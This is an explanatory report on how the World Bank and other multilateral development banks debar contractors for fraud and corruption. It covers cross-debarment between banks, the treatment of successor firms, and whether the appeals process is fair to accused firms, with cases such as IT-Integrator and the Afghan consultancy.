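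One of the firms released in fiscal 2025 was a state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific that had been under sanction for more than a decade. Mayer Brown takes the case as a sign that engaging early with the ICO can speed up release. The case is weak evidence for that because the sanction lasted so long, but it does show that a firm can come back after more than ten years.

### Affiliates

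To stop a debarred firm from bidding through a subsidiary, the Bank can extend a sanction to any affiliate, meaning any company or person that controls the respondent, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A parent or sister company gets its own copy of the accusations and the same procedural rights as the respondent, but it normally has to argue its case in a joint submission. The Bank can also limit a sanction to one division of a company.

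Affiliates can far outnumber the firms accused. In 2024 the Asian Development Bank sanctioned 10 firms and three individuals, and the sanctions also covered 529 affiliates. That is an average of about 41 for each firm or individual, though a few large corporate groups probably account for most of them.

### Successors

A debarred firm might also close and move its business into a new company. The Bank could extend a sanction to such a successor, but until 2023 its rules did not define "successor" or give a detailed procedure for identifying one.

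This caused trouble in 2017, when the Bank added a technology company to its public debarment list as the successor to another firm. The World Bank's *Issuance of Sanctions Board Decision No. 101* (2017) names the company as IT-Integrator and its predecessor as Information Computer Systems. The predecessor had received a minimum debarment of three years in 2014 and another 22 and a half years in 2016. IT-Integrator stood to inherit what remained of these debarments, though the Bank had not accused it of the misconduct behind them.

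IT-Integrator appealed, and the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 101* (2017) reviews INT's evidence point by point. INT argued that both firms worked with the same large technology suppliers, but the Board replied that nearly every large company in the industry did. The supposedly shared address was a business complex where the two firms had offices in different buildings. INT claimed that a former director of the debarred firm was now IT-Integrator's chief accountant, but his LinkedIn page, which INT itself had submitted, showed that he had left in 2011. Only four of IT-Integrator's 41 managers had worked for the older firm, which once had more than 1,000 employees.

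IT-Integrator had bought some of the firm's assets after the firm went into liquidation. These included a production unit worth 7 percent of IT-Integrator's total assets and two contracts that brought in 0.026 percent of its turnover in 2016. The Board found no observable basis for calling IT-Integrator a successor and ruled that the Bank had abused its discretion. By then IT-Integrator had been on the list for almost four months. Abuse of discretion is hard for a company to prove, because the Board does not overturn a decision merely because it would have decided differently.

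The World Bank procedures of November 2023 define a successor as an entity that "continues to carry out a significant part" of the sanctioned firm's business operations. Hogan Lovells sees the change as a response to the IT-Integrator decision. INT must now present its evidence to the SDO, who decides whether it is sufficient and notifies the company. If the original sanction is a debarment, the company is suspended at once. The company then has 15 days to object, and the SDO has another 15 to decide. An accused firm, by comparison, has 90 days to file an appeal. The company can still appeal to the Sanctions Board, but any suspension continues during the appeal, and the Board still reviews the decision for abuse of discretion.

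The new definition would probably not have covered IT-Integrator, because the Board found that the assets it bought were an even smaller share of the debarred firm's business than of IT-Integrator's own. But the definition could cover an honest buyer, because it depends on how much of the sanctioned firm's business continues, however little that business matters to its new owner. A multinational that buys a small debarred contractor and keeps it running could become a successor even if the contractor brings in a tiny fraction of the multinational's revenue. Hogan Lovells suggests that such a buyer may be able to negotiate with INT to limit how far the sanction extends.

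## How does one bank's debarment bind the others?

Until 2010, a firm that the World Bank had debarred could keep working on development projects under its own name by going to another development bank. Several of these banks, each owned by many states, finance roads, power lines and clinics in poorer countries, and each had its own sanctions process. According to the World Bank's March 2010 board paper, only the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had a procedure for enforcing another bank's debarments. A builder debarred for forging certificates on a World Bank road project could still bid on a road financed by the Asian Development Bank.

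The World Bank Group, the African Development Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the EBRD and the Inter-American Development Bank have agreed to enforce each other's debarments, which is known as cross-debarment. They signed the *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions* (World Bank Group, 2010), usually called the Cross-Debarment Agreement, on April 9, 2010. According to *Cross Debarment*, an encyclopedia entry (Fromageau, 2016), it took effect in June 2010 for the Asian bank and the EBRD, July 2010 for the World Bank, May 2011 for the Inter-American bank and July 2012 for the African bank.

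The World Bank's managers had to explain why it could punish misconduct that did not involve its own money. Its power to debar comes from its duty to protect its loans, and the managers conceded that cross-debarment was "something of a departure" from that basis. They argued that a firm that has cheated one lender is a risk to others, and that the World Bank's own debarments would work better if four other banks enforced them too. The first argument supports taking another bank's finding seriously, but enforcing it automatically depends more on the second, because the system would be much less effective if every bank reopened every case.

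### Why there is no joint board

In 2009 the banks considered going further and creating a Joint Sanctions Board to hear cases from all of them. Fromageau reports that the World Bank favored the idea. But each bank would have had to give up control of its own rules and oversight, and the banks wanted to keep some say over cases from their own projects. They also worried about how a shared tribunal might affect their legal immunities. The World Bank hoped smaller regional banks would join later, but expected them to have the same objections.

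The banks also considered letting each bank re-examine a case before enforcing the result. They rejected this because it would be slow and expensive, and the banks might disagree. If one bank debarred a firm for four years and another cleared it on the same evidence, both would look bad. The World Bank's managers thought firms might then sue whichever bank had been strictest.

The banks chose to enforce each other's debarments automatically. When one bank gives notice of a debarment, the others check whether it meets the Agreement's conditions, but they don't reconsider whether the firm is guilty. A mistake by one bank can therefore shut an innocent firm out of all five.

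The European Investment Bank took part in the 2009 talks but did not sign. Its sanctions system was unfinished, and EU courts and other EU bodies could review its debarments. If it had enforced a World Bank debarment, the firm could have challenged that in an EU court, even though no court had been involved in the original decision. The banks agreed that it was too early for the European Investment Bank to join, and it kept attending their discussions while it considered how it might join later.

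### The conditions for automatic enforcement

After debarring a firm, a bank must promptly send the other four the firm's name, the misconduct it found and the terms of the debarment. They must enforce the debarment "as soon as practicable" if it meets these conditions:

- The finding involves fraud, corruption, collusion or coercion, which all five banks define in the same way.
- The first bank has made its decision public.
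- The initial period of debarment is longer than one year.
- The first bank made its decision within ten years of the misconduct.
- The first bank made its own finding, instead of just recognizing a decision by a national authority or another international body.

The decision must also date from after the Agreement took effect for the bank that made it, which matters little now.

Agencies that hire contractors generally learn of debarments from published lists. A bank can also prevent the other banks from enforcing a debarment by not publishing it. Fromageau found that the Asian Development Bank did not publish most of its debarments, though it did name some firms, including repeat offenders. The other banks could not enforce the unpublished debarments. More recent figures are consistent with that practice. Mayer Brown's *Multilateral Development Bank Sanctions* (2025) reports that the Asian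 bank submitted only one firm and 227 affiliates to the other banks in 2024, fewer than half of the parties it sanctioned that year. Secrecy need not explain the whole gap, because some of the rest may have received short debarments or stayed eligible on conditions. In the same year, the Asian bank enforced other banks' debarments against 87 firms and nine individuals.

The Agreement's ten-year limit is stricter than the World Bank's own because it runs from the misconduct to the decision, while the World Bank only requires INT to submit the case in time. If INT submits a case in the ninth year and the Sanctions Board decides it in the eleventh, the World Bank can debar the firm, but the other banks do not have to enforce the debarment.

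The other banks have to enforce a debarment only if it rests on the first bank's own finding of misconduct. If a French court convicts a company of bribery and a development bank debars the company solely because of the conviction, the other four don't have to enforce the debarment. The bank can still use the judgment as evidence in its own proceedings, and the others must then enforce a resulting debarment if it meets the remaining conditions.

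### Thirteen months and twelve months

The one-year threshold exists because exclusion by all five banks could ruin a firm that depends on development contracts. The World Bank's managers thought this too harsh for some lesser cases and likely to provoke lawsuits. They also saw the threshold as a reward for cooperation, because a firm that helped investigators enough might have its term cut to a year or less. The shortest term for any firm the World Bank itself debarred in fiscal 2025 was 15 months.

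The African Development Bank announced two decisions on consecutive days in September 2026, of which only the first should bind the other banks. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Debars China Railway 20th Bureau Group Corporation Ltd* (2026) reports the first, a 13-month debarment of the Chinese construction company for fraud on a road program in Cameroon. The bank will release the company only after it completes a compliance program. The debarment is public, rests on the African bank's own investigation and is a month over the threshold, so the other four banks should enforce it unless the fraud was more than ten years old.

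The second announcement, allAfrica's *African Development Bank Imposes a 12-Month Conditional Non-Debarment On Keeps Construction Company* (2026), concerns KEEPS, a builder registered in Somaliland that committed fraud on a water program there. KEEPS received 12 months of conditional non-debarment, so it can keep bidding for the African bank's contracts while it sets up a compliance program. The other banks therefore have no debarment to enforce. If KEEPS does not carry out the program, the African bank will debar it until it does. The announcement sets no minimum term for that debarment, so it is unclear whether the initial period would exceed one year.

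The African bank disclosed little about either fraud, so the difference in treatment is hard to assess. Thirteen months is an odd length for a debarment. The bank may have wanted to exceed the one-year threshold, or the number may have resulted from its weighing of aggravating and mitigating factors. Either way, the last month matters far more than the first twelve, because a debarment longer than a year excludes the firm from all five banks instead of one.

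### What the banks promise each other about procedure

A bank that enforces another bank's decision without re-examining it needs a reason to trust the process behind it. Under the Agreement, each bank declares that its sanctions system meets a common minimum. The bank must use the four shared definitions and follow common principles for fair and impartial investigations. The people who decide a case must be separate from those who investigate it. The procedures must be written, public, and give the accused notice and a chance to respond. A finding of misconduct requires that it be "more probable than not", and the bank must have a range of sanctions to fit the penalty to the case.

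The Agreement's minimum does not include outside judges, an oral hearing or an appeal. The World Bank's Sanctions Board goes beyond that minimum, so in principle another bank could debar a firm under weaker protections than the World Bank's and still have the World Bank enforce the debarment.

The World Bank's part in recognizing another bank's debarment is mostly clerical. Under the 2010 plan, INT would receive the notice, look for legal or institutional obstacles, and consult the Bank's procurement officials, its lawyers and its private-sector arms. If no one objected, a procurement official would add the name to the list. Unresolved disagreements would go to senior management. The plan included no hearing for the firm, which had already had a chance to respond at the first bank. By fiscal 2025 the Office of Suspension and Debarment was recognizing other banks' debarments, according to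 Mayer Brown.

### Opting out

A bank can decline to enforce a particular debarment if enforcement would be "inconsistent with its legal or other institutional considerations", a phrase that could cover almost anything. It must tell the other four banks that it is opting out but need not explain why, and they continue to enforce the debarment.

A bank that declines to follow another bank's debarment does not have to say why. This protects firms in the World Bank's Voluntary Disclosure Program, which promises confidentiality to firms that report their own misconduct. If another bank debarred one of these firms and the World Bank had to explain why it would not follow, the explanation would reveal that the firm was in the program. The World Bank's managers also expected to opt out when the Bank had already settled with a firm over the same conduct without debarring it, and they wanted some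 protection against another bank imposing an "egregiously sweeping" sanction. Fromageau adds that a bank might opt out when the debarred firm is important to a development effort, especially in an emergency.

The first of these exceptions could become a loophole. A firm that learned the Asian Development Bank was investigating it might rush to confess to the World Bank, hoping to stay eligible there. To prevent this, the World Bank planned to ask applicants whether anyone else was investigating them, exchange lists of firms under investigation with the other banks, and cancel the agreement of any firm that had joined knowing it was under investigation elsewhere.

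No bank had used the opt-out by early 2016, according to Fromageau. An outsider would struggle to detect later use, because the Agreement requires notice only to the other banks. A bank can also refuse to enforce a debarment, without opting out, if it believes the conditions are not met. Fromageau found this was also rare.

### Who controls the term

Only the bank that imposed a debarment can change its length. If it made release conditional on reform, the other four keep the firm out until the first bank is satisfied. For example, the World Bank debarred the Dutch company GenKey for at least 18 months, and Mayer Brown reports that the other banks enforced the debarment. Orrick's *Multilateral Development Banks Issue Debarment Notices for Fraudulent and Obstructive Practices* (2025) adds that the African Development Bank also debarred GenKey's subsidiary, GenKey Africa, for the same period.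 To work for any of the five banks again, GenKey has to convince only the World Bank's compliance office, but if that office extends the debarment, the extension applies at all five.

Another bank can still bring its own case against a debarred firm for separate misconduct. A second debarment can run alongside the first or begin when the first ends, and the other banks would normally enforce it too.

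Because a debarment by one bank can shut a company out of all five, the banks have less reason to duplicate each other's work. The World Bank's managers expected that if two banks were investigating the same company over different projects, they would agree on which had the stronger case and let that one go ahead. Each bank would still run its own investigation, but they would share more evidence.

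### How many debarments cross over

Between 2010 and 2015 the five banks enforced each other's debarments about 2,300 times, according to figures Fromageau compiled from their reports and websites. This total counts a firm once for each bank that enforces its debarment. In April 2013 the World Bank debarred SNC-Lavalin Inc., a Canadian construction firm, and 196 affiliates for ten years. All four other banks enforced these debarments, which added 788 to the total and made up about two-thirds of that year's enforcements. The World Bank made only 138 of the 2,300 enforcements.

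In fiscal 2025 the World Bank enforced 20 debarments imposed by other banks and notified them of 26 of its own, according to Mayer Brown. Of the 20, 16 came from the Inter-American Development Bank, three from the EBRD and one from the Asian Development Bank, according to the World Bank's data.

Seven of the 16 concerned the Telconet group. The Inter-American bank debarred Telconet S.A., an Ecuadorian company, for 11 years for corruption. It imposed the same term on two individuals and four other companies, two in Ecuador, one in the United States and one in the Bahamas. All seven must meet conditions before they can become eligible again.

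Telconet's 11-year debarment is more than twice the longest minimum term that the World Bank itself imposed that year, and nearly four times the Bank's three-year starting point. The World Bank did not try the case, though it might have reached a similar figure if it had. If it thought 11 years excessive, it could not shorten the term but could only opt out of the debarment entirely, which would leave Telconet free to bid for World Bank contracts at once.

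The World Bank also has to enforce fixed-term debarments, which it now seldom imposes itself. All of its own debarments in fiscal 2025 came with conditions for release, but ten of the 20 it adopted from other banks were for fixed terms. The Inter-American Development Bank debarred MAFAP, an Argentine company, for seven years for fraud and collusion. When that term ends, MAFAP will be able to bid for World Bank contracts without having to show that it has reformed.

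### Debarments for obstruction alone

The Agreement left out obstruction because in 2010 only the World Bank treated it as a separate offence. All five banks now prohibit it, according to Mayer Brown. The EBRD's description of its sanctions system lists obstructive practices alongside theft and misuse of the bank's resources.

But the Agreement still refers to the four practices that the banks defined in 2006, and the World Bank's fiscal 2025 data still link to the April 2010 text. A debarment for obstruction alone therefore does not appear to qualify for automatic enforcement. A debarment for both obstruction and fraud does qualify, because the finding need only rest "in whole or in part" on one of the four practices. For example, in fiscal 2025 the World Bank enforced 11-year debarments that the Inter-American bank had imposed on a German company and two individuals for fraud, corruption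 and obstruction.

The banks' practice is less clear. In July 2025 the World Bank debarred Thi Son, a Vietnamese timber trader, for at least one year because the firm refused to hand over documents. Orrick describes GenKey's debarment as eligible for cross-debarment but does not say the same of Thi Son's. Thi Son's term was too short to qualify whatever the offence, so the case does not show whether the banks cross-debar firms for refusing to hand over documents.

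A better test is the three debarments that the World Bank imposed for obstruction alone in fiscal 2025, on two companies and one individual, all for at least 18 months. Its data do not show whether the other banks debarred them too. All 28 of its debarments that year were long enough to qualify for cross-debarment. It reported 26 debarments to the other banks, close to the 25 that remain without the three obstruction cases. This is only weak evidence that it holds obstruction cases back, because some of the 26 may date from the year before.

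If that reading is right, a firm with something to hide has a reason to obstruct. It can lose access to five banks if an audit shows that it paid bribes, but may lose access to only one if it refuses the audit and INT cannot prove any other misconduct.

### Who else follows the lists

No bank seems to have joined the original five. Mayer Brown named the same members in November 2025, and *Multilateral Development Banks and Debarment*, a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, lists them too. A new bank needs the consent of every existing member and must sign a letter accepting the Agreement's common standards. By 2016, the Islamic Development Bank had declared that it wanted to join. That year, Fromageau also saw the Nordic Investment Bank and two regional lenders, one for the Caribbean and one for the Black Sea, as possible candidates.

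A lender can refuse business to debarred firms without joining the Agreement. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened after the Agreement was signed, includes the five banks' debarments in its own list. According to AIIB's *Debarment List*, every firm on it is ineligible for the bank's projects until the firm's debarment ends. In Devex's *AIIB voluntarily adopts MDBs cross debarment list*, an AIIB official described this as a voluntary step and said the bank wished to join the Agreement at some point. Fromageau reports that Japan's aid agency has also indicated that it might recognize the five banks' debarments on its own.

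The AIIB enforces the five banks' debarments, but the Agreement does not require them to enforce the AIIB's. A firm that the World Bank debars for two years loses access to at least six lenders, while a firm that the AIIB debars for the same fraud may still be able to bid at the other five.

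## Is the process fair to the accused firm?

A firm can defend itself only at the bank that accuses it, because five development banks enforce each other's debarments without reopening the case. The World Bank sets the rules for that defense in its own sanctions procedures, which it can amend at any time, "with or without notice". The new version applies to every case in which the SDO has not yet issued a notice. The procedures include a disclaimer that they "do not in themselves confer any rights or privileges". This is hard to reconcile with another clause, which lets the Bank waive any of the rules as long as the waiver doesn't affect the parties' "due process rights".

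In practice, a firm that appeals gets a serious hearing. In June 2025, the Sanctions Board cleared everyone accused in two cases, even though INT had worked on them for years and the SDO had found the evidence sufficient. Most sanctioned firms never appeal, and they get much less protection.

### Who accuses and who judges

Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general and senior United Nations official, carried out the 2002 review that led the Bank to replace its committee of employees with the two-tier system. The World Bank's digest of the Sanctions Board's case law (2023) describes the change as a way to make the process more efficient and protect the independence of the people who decide cases.

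The second tier took longer to become independent. An article in the National Law Review described a Board with four outside members and three senior Bank employees. The Bank did not limit membership to outsiders until 2016.

One objection is that the Bank is still the victim of the fraud, the prosecutor and the author of the rules. The Bank replies that it has separated the people who investigate cases from those who decide them. Under its policy, neither the SDO nor the judges may take instructions from the Bank's management, its Executive Directors or any member government. The judges may not discuss a case privately with either side. They stepped aside from cases 17 times between 2010 and the digest's publication in 2023 because of actual or apparent conflicts of interest. The Bank's lawyers may advise the SDO and the Board on what a rule means, but not on how strong the evidence is or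 who should win.

This answers the objection about the prosecutor better than the one about the rules, because the Bank's lawyers can determine through their advice who has to prove what. In a 2010 opinion that the Board still applies, the legal department advised that INT does not have to prove a firm's state of mind to establish corruption. INT can point to outward facts that suggest an improper purpose, and the firm must then show that it had no corrupt intent.

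The judges' backgrounds could also raise doubts. According to the World Bank, Philip Daltrop, who became the Board's chair in June 2025, has spent most of a 35-year legal career at development banks. He once ran the office that investigates misconduct at the Asian Development Bank. A judge with that background knows how procurement fraud works, but may see a case as an investigator would. Daltrop's record so far gives little support to that worry, since he sat on both panels that cleared the respondents in June 2025.

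### Evidence the firm cannot see

An accused firm receives the charges and INT's evidence, including anything that helps the firm. It has no right to search the Bank's files, and the SDO can let INT keep some of its evidence secret.

The Bank could already withhold evidence before it revised its procedures in November 2023. In Decision No. 136, from 2022, the Board refused to let INT use incriminating evidence that it would not show to the respondent, according to LexBlog. The revision widened the grounds for secrecy but added a safeguard. The World Bank now allows INT to withhold evidence for three reasons:

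- Disclosure might endanger someone's life, health, safety or well-being, which can include their data privacy.
- Disclosure would break a promise to a firm in the Voluntary Disclosure Program.
- The Bank's Staff Rules forbid disclosure.

INT must also show that the firm could still give a "meaningful response" without the evidence. The firm learns from the notice that the SDO has withheld evidence. If the firm appeals, the Board reviews the request to withhold it afresh. If the Board refuses the request, INT can drop the case, withdraw the evidence, or ask to disclose it in a limited way, either by redacting it or by letting the firm read it at a Bank office without making copies.

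Some secrecy is justified because an employee who reports a bribe may be in danger if the employer learns who talked. The Staff Rules are a weaker reason for secrecy because the Bank writes them and could change them to widen the exception. The firm also never sees INT's request, so it cannot explain why the missing evidence matters to its defense. If the firm doesn't appeal, only the SDO checks the request.

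A firm cannot cross-examine witnesses, so it can do little to test the evidence it does see. The Board cannot make a witness attend, though the judges questioned a willing one in one of the two 2025 cases. Otherwise, their main remedy is to give less weight to untested evidence.

### The Chinese bribery case

The Board used that remedy in the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 144* (2025), which concerned a flood and drainage project in Laibin, China. A construction firm had won a contract worth about $11 million. Chinese courts later convicted several people of arranging bribes on the project, and the verdicts described payments to steer this contract to the firm. INT accused the firm of corruption, relying mainly on those verdicts.

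The firm did not dispute that someone had paid bribes, but argued that the two men involved had acted for themselves. According to the verdicts, one of them had delivered a bag containing 440,000 yuan in cash. When INT interviewed him, he admitted handing over a bag but said he did not know what was in it. The Board found too little evidence that he had knowingly taken part, and then considered the second man, who had allegedly instructed him.

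The Board concluded that the second man had probably paid at least one bribe. But the firm had no written contract with him until August 2016, the month after it won the work. In their verdicts, the courts called him "affiliated" with the firm without explaining how, and they relied mostly on confessions from trials in which the firm took no part. INT had no agreement or correspondence showing that he represented the firm when he bribed the officials, so the Board did not hold the firm responsible.

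INT also accused the firm of fraud, alleging that it had promised 11 key staff in its bid and then used other people. The firm produced labor contracts, project records naming most of the 11, and a letter from the project's supervisor confirming that all of them had reported to the site. INT doubted these documents, but the case file did not show that INT had tried to verify the letter or had interviewed any key staff except the first project manager. The Board said that gaps in the firm's records were not enough to prove that it had replaced its staff.

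The decision protects firms from liability for bribery when INT cannot prove the briber's connection to them. It could also help companies that win work through informal middlemen and keep no record of the relationship. The Board saw this risk. It accepted that the firm's practice of giving little supervision or pay to the people who pursued its contracts may have encouraged misconduct, and suggested that the firm reconsider it.

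The Board is similarly cautious about acquittals in national courts. In Decision No. 136, issued in 2022, it debarred a managing director for two years over a 2009 bid in Romania, even though a criminal court had acquitted the director of the same allegations, LexBlog reports. The two results are compatible because a criminal court needs stronger proof. But a firm that has won in court may have to defend itself again at the Bank, possibly much later.

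### The Afghan payment

The other 2025 case involved a payment that looked very much like a bribe. The World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 145* (2025) describes a consulting firm working for Afghanistan's central bank on a contract financed by the World Bank. The central bank's procurement director demanded money from the firm's owner and asked whether the owner could pay in cash. The director then sent him another company's bank details and told him not to mention the director's name when he paid. Ten days later, the owner authorized a transfer of $48,000 to that account. When the owner later accused officials of extortion, he left out the payment, and he admitted it only after INT had found the transfer.

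The Board agreed that these facts suggested corruption, so the firm had to show that it had no corrupt intent. The owner said that officials had repeatedly insulted the firm for using free food and office space at the central bank, but would not let it pay for them. When they rescheduled a meeting while he was on his way to Kabul, he lost his temper and paid off what he saw as a "moral debt".

Some of the evidence supported this odd story. The contract set aside exactly $48,000 for office rent, and the transfer order gave "office rent" as its purpose. The director had demanded much more, about $327,000. INT suggested that the firm had paid to get its invoices approved, but the finance ministry had issued a check for them two weeks earlier. INT also suggested that the firm wanted to save its contract, but within weeks the owner told an official that he had been thinking of ending it himself.

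The Board found that the firm had probably not meant to influence anyone improperly. It called the circumstances "very unusual", and another panel could easily have decided the other way. Still, the case shows that a firm can overcome strong initial evidence, even when it has to prove its own lack of intent.

INT's second accusation failed for a simpler reason: it relied on an incomplete translation. The firm had bid for a training contract in Kazakhstan and claimed experience from two projects in Russia. INT asked a Russian ministry to check and submitted its own translation of the reply, in which the ministry said it had no joint projects with the firm. The translation left out a phrase in which the ministry asked for more information so that it could check "previous years". The omission mattered because the work dated from 2004. INT conceded the point only after the Board's chair asked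 about it directly.

INT's evidence had other problems. It had misplaced part of the recording of its interview with the owner, so its transcript was incomplete. At the hearing, INT said it had a transcript of an interview with a senior Afghan official, but it later admitted that it had neither recorded nor transcribed that interview. The Board gave no weight to the summary that INT submitted instead, which was newly written from five-year-old notes.

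The Board described INT's lapses as "troubling" but found no evidence of bad faith, bias or a failure of due process. A firm that exposes serious mistakes by INT can win its case, but the Board has no authority to discipline INT's staff, and the procedures do not provide for compensation.

The SDO had found INT's evidence sufficient and recommended debarring the firm for at least three years and seven months. The firm apparently sent the SDO no Explanation, so the SDO probably could not have known that the translation was wrong. If the firm had not appealed, the debarment would have taken effect without anyone checking the translation against the original.

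### Punished before the hearing

In September 2022, while INT was still investigating, the SDO suspended the consultant on the Afghan contract and the consultant's owner. They first appeared before a judge 29 months later. By the time the Board cleared them in June 2025, they had been ineligible for Bank-financed contracts for two years and nine months.

Much of this time passed before the Bank formally accused them. If the Bank kept to its one-year limit on suspensions during an investigation, INT submitted the case by September 2023, and the SDO took at least six months to issue the notice, which came in April 2024. The suspension continues during the SDO's review, however long that takes.

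Winning the appeal made the owner eligible only about eight months sooner. The SDO had recommended that he serve at least another 20 months, after giving him some credit for the suspension. Without an appeal, that term would have run from around July 2024 until at least around March 2026. Winning also spared him a public finding of corruption and the conditions for release. His firm gained more time, since its recommended minimum would have run until early 2028.

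The Bank suspends firms early to protect its money. If it had to wait for a final decision, a firm cheating on one project could keep winning new contracts for years. The SDO's check of the evidence and the firm's right to object in writing are reasonable safeguards for a short suspension, but they are weak protection against one that lasts nearly three years. The SDO who imposed the suspension also decides whether to lift it. When the consultant complained to the Sanctions Board that the SDO had improperly extended the early suspension, the Board replied that it had no authority to review the extension.

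The Chinese construction firm received its notice in May 2024 and waited 13 months for the Board's decision. In its Explanation, the firm argued that it was not liable. The SDO reduced the recommended minimum sanction from four and a half years to four because the firm had taken corrective action, but did not withdraw the notice. The Board cleared the firm 11 months after the firm sent its Explanation.

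A suspension is less public than a debarment, and the World Bank withholds the names of respondents that the Board clears. This limits the damage to their reputation among other customers. But the borrowers who might have hired them for Bank-financed work can see the suspension.

A suspended firm also has to be careful about defending itself in public. The consultant put case records on a website and planned a documentary about its treatment. The SDO counted breaches of confidentiality against the firm and its owner. The Board cleared them both but warned that further disclosures could lead to new sanctions, because it worried that publicity could make individual Bank employees targets. That is a fair reason to protect names and sensitive documents, but a less convincing reason to stop a company from telling its customers why it thinks an accusation is false.

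### Pressure to settle

These delays give a firm a strong reason to settle, even if it believes it could win. A small company that depends on development contracts might reasonably accept an 18-month debarment rather than pay lawyers, wait out a long suspension and risk a four-year one.

The Bank answers that settlement is voluntary. Both sides must certify that the firm signed freely, knew the terms and was not under duress, and the SDO can reject the agreement if this is untrue. This check should catch threats and misunderstandings, but probably not the pressure of the process itself, because a firm can fully understand a settlement and still sign it only because waiting would do it too much harm.

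In the Afghan case, the consultant accused INT of using coercive tactics in settlement talks. According to the World Bank decision, INT had offered the possibility of a settlement if the firm and its owner admitted wrongdoing, but the Board found no evidence that INT had acted improperly in making the offer.

Before a phone call with INT, the firm's lawyer wrote that any discussion must be "without prejudice", a legal term meaning that neither side could later use what was said as evidence. INT held the call without objecting to this condition, but then submitted its own summary of the call. The summary included remarks that sounded like admissions, which the lawyer denied making.

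INT argued that formal settlement talks had not yet begun and that the English rule on such conversations did not apply at the Bank. The Board agreed that the rule did not bind it and admitted the summary, but gave it no weight and called INT's reliance on it "disingenuous and deeply troubling". Firms can take some comfort from that, but the protection came from the Board's assessment of this particular summary, so a cautious lawyer would now get INT's written agreement before discussing a settlement.

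### How often an appeal helps

The Sanctions Board often disagrees with the SDO. Among respondents that contested their cases between fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2022, the World Bank reports these results:

| The Board's decision, compared with the first tier's recommendation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lighter sanction | 49% |
| Heavier sanction | 23% |
| Same sanction | 14% |
| No sanction | 14% |

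So 63 percent did better by appealing and 23 percent did worse. By comparison, about 2 percent of the Explanations firms have sent the SDO ended with the case closed.

The Bank considers these differences a sign of a healthy system, because the Board has more evidence and hears from both sides. That is a fair point about the Board, but it is less reassuring about the first tier, because half of all sanctioned respondents accepted the SDO's decision by default. If the Board would have changed their sanctions as often as it changed those of firms that appealed, many of these respondents are serving the wrong term. The true share is probably lower than among firms that appealed, since firms with good arguments are more likely to appeal, but nobody can measure it because the Board never saw the uncontested cases.

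The risk of a heavier sanction and the cost of a lawyer may each discourage some appeals. The Board charges no fees, pays for interpreters at hearings and lets people take part by video, but lawyers were involved in only 51 percent of its cases through fiscal 2022. Some respondents may have managed well without one, but an appeal can depend on how the burden of proof shifts or which edition of the Bank's guidelines applies, and a small supplier is unlikely to know much about either.

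After the two clearances, the Board's next two decisions went against the respondents. The first set the 15-month minimum for Aktif Elektroteknik, which the World Bank announced in *Issuance of Sanctions Board Decision No. 146* (2026). In the second, Decision No. 147 of June 8, 2026, the Board debarred Webmasters Kenya Ltd and its director for at least five years for fraud and obstruction, as Munde (2026) reports in *World Bank sanctions eCitizen director James Ayugi and his company*. The Board found that they had misrepresented the availability of two key experts for a contract.

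The Kenyan and Chinese cases both involved claims about key staff. In the Chinese case, INT could not prove that the firm had replaced the people it promised. In the Kenyan case, the Board found both misrepresentation and obstruction, and set a minimum term of five years, compared with the usual starting point of three. The Board is evidently willing both to clear firms and to impose long sanctions, although four decisions are too few to show how often it does either.

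The range of sanctions helps the Board match the penalty to the misconduct. Through fiscal 2022, 57 percent of the sanctions it imposed were debarments with conditional release and 34 percent were fixed-term debarments. Another 8 percent were letters of reprimand, and 1 percent were conditional non-debarments.

### Reasons in public

The detailed criticism of INT is public because the Board publishes its full decisions under World Bank rules in force since 2011. Anyone can read how the judges weighed each piece of evidence and which earlier decisions they followed, which does more to expose mistakes than most of the system's other safeguards. A firm can use those precedents in its defense, and the Board has to justify any departure from them to informed readers.

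The Bank does not publish everything, however. The SDO's published decisions in uncontested cases often follow a review in which the firm said nothing. The Bank need not publish the text of settlements, which account for 31 percent of sanctioned respondents since fiscal 2007, so outsiders cannot tell whether INT offers similar terms to firms that did similar things. In the Afghan case, the chair also refused the respondents' request for a transcript of their closed hearing.

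### Why a firm can't take the Bank to court

The Sanctions Board's decision is final, and a firm that loses cannot appeal to a national court. The World Bank states in its procedures that nothing in them waives its legal immunities, which come mainly from its Articles of Agreement.

The Supreme Court of Canada explained how far the Bank's immunities reach in World Bank Group v. Wallace (2016). The case arose from a prosecution over alleged plans to bribe officials on the Padma Bridge project in Bangladesh. INT had shared information with the Canadian police, who used it to get permission for wiretaps. The defendants wanted INT's internal records to challenge the wiretaps, and a trial judge ordered the Bank to produce some of them.

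The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that order. The Articles make the Bank's archives "inviolable", and the court held that this covers INT's investigation files. The Bank had not given up this protection by sharing some of the documents with the police. INT's investigators were also immune from the defendants' subpoenas. Only the Bank could waive that immunity, and it had not expressly done so.

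The reasoning in Wallace would make a debarment very hard to challenge in Canada, although the case did not concern one. Even if a firm could get a court to hear its case, it could not force INT to hand over its files or its investigators to testify. The ruling also lets the Bank choose which evidence to give prosecutors and withhold the rest from the people they accuse.

American law seemed to become less favorable to international organizations with Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019). Farmers and fishermen in India had sued the Bank Group's private-sector lender over damage from a coal-fired power plant it helped finance. Lower courts had dismissed the suit because they considered such organizations almost completely immune. The US Supreme Court disagreed, ruling seven to one that the relevant American statute gives international organizations the same immunity as foreign governments,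 which people can sue over some commercial activities connected to the United States.

The ruling helped the plaintiffs less than it first appeared to. The Supreme Court noted that an organization's founding treaty could give it broader immunity, and that some development lending may not be commercial. Lower courts later dismissed the suit again because the central conduct had taken place in India.

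A debarred firm that sued the World Bank would face several obstacles. The Bank's Articles permit some lawsuits against it, but in Mendaro v. World Bank (1983) an American appeals court read that permission narrowly. It reasoned that the Bank's members had meant to allow suits that help the Bank do its work, such as those by lenders and bondholders, who might not deal with a borrower they could not sue. A contractor challenging its debarment does not fit easily into that group. The firm would also have to persuade a court that debarment is a commercial act. The Bank's claim that it is only choosing whom its money pays would help the firm here, because it makes debarment sound like an ordinary business decision. But the firm's own complaint that the Bank has tried and punished it would strengthen the case for immunity, since trial and punishment sound more like acts of government.

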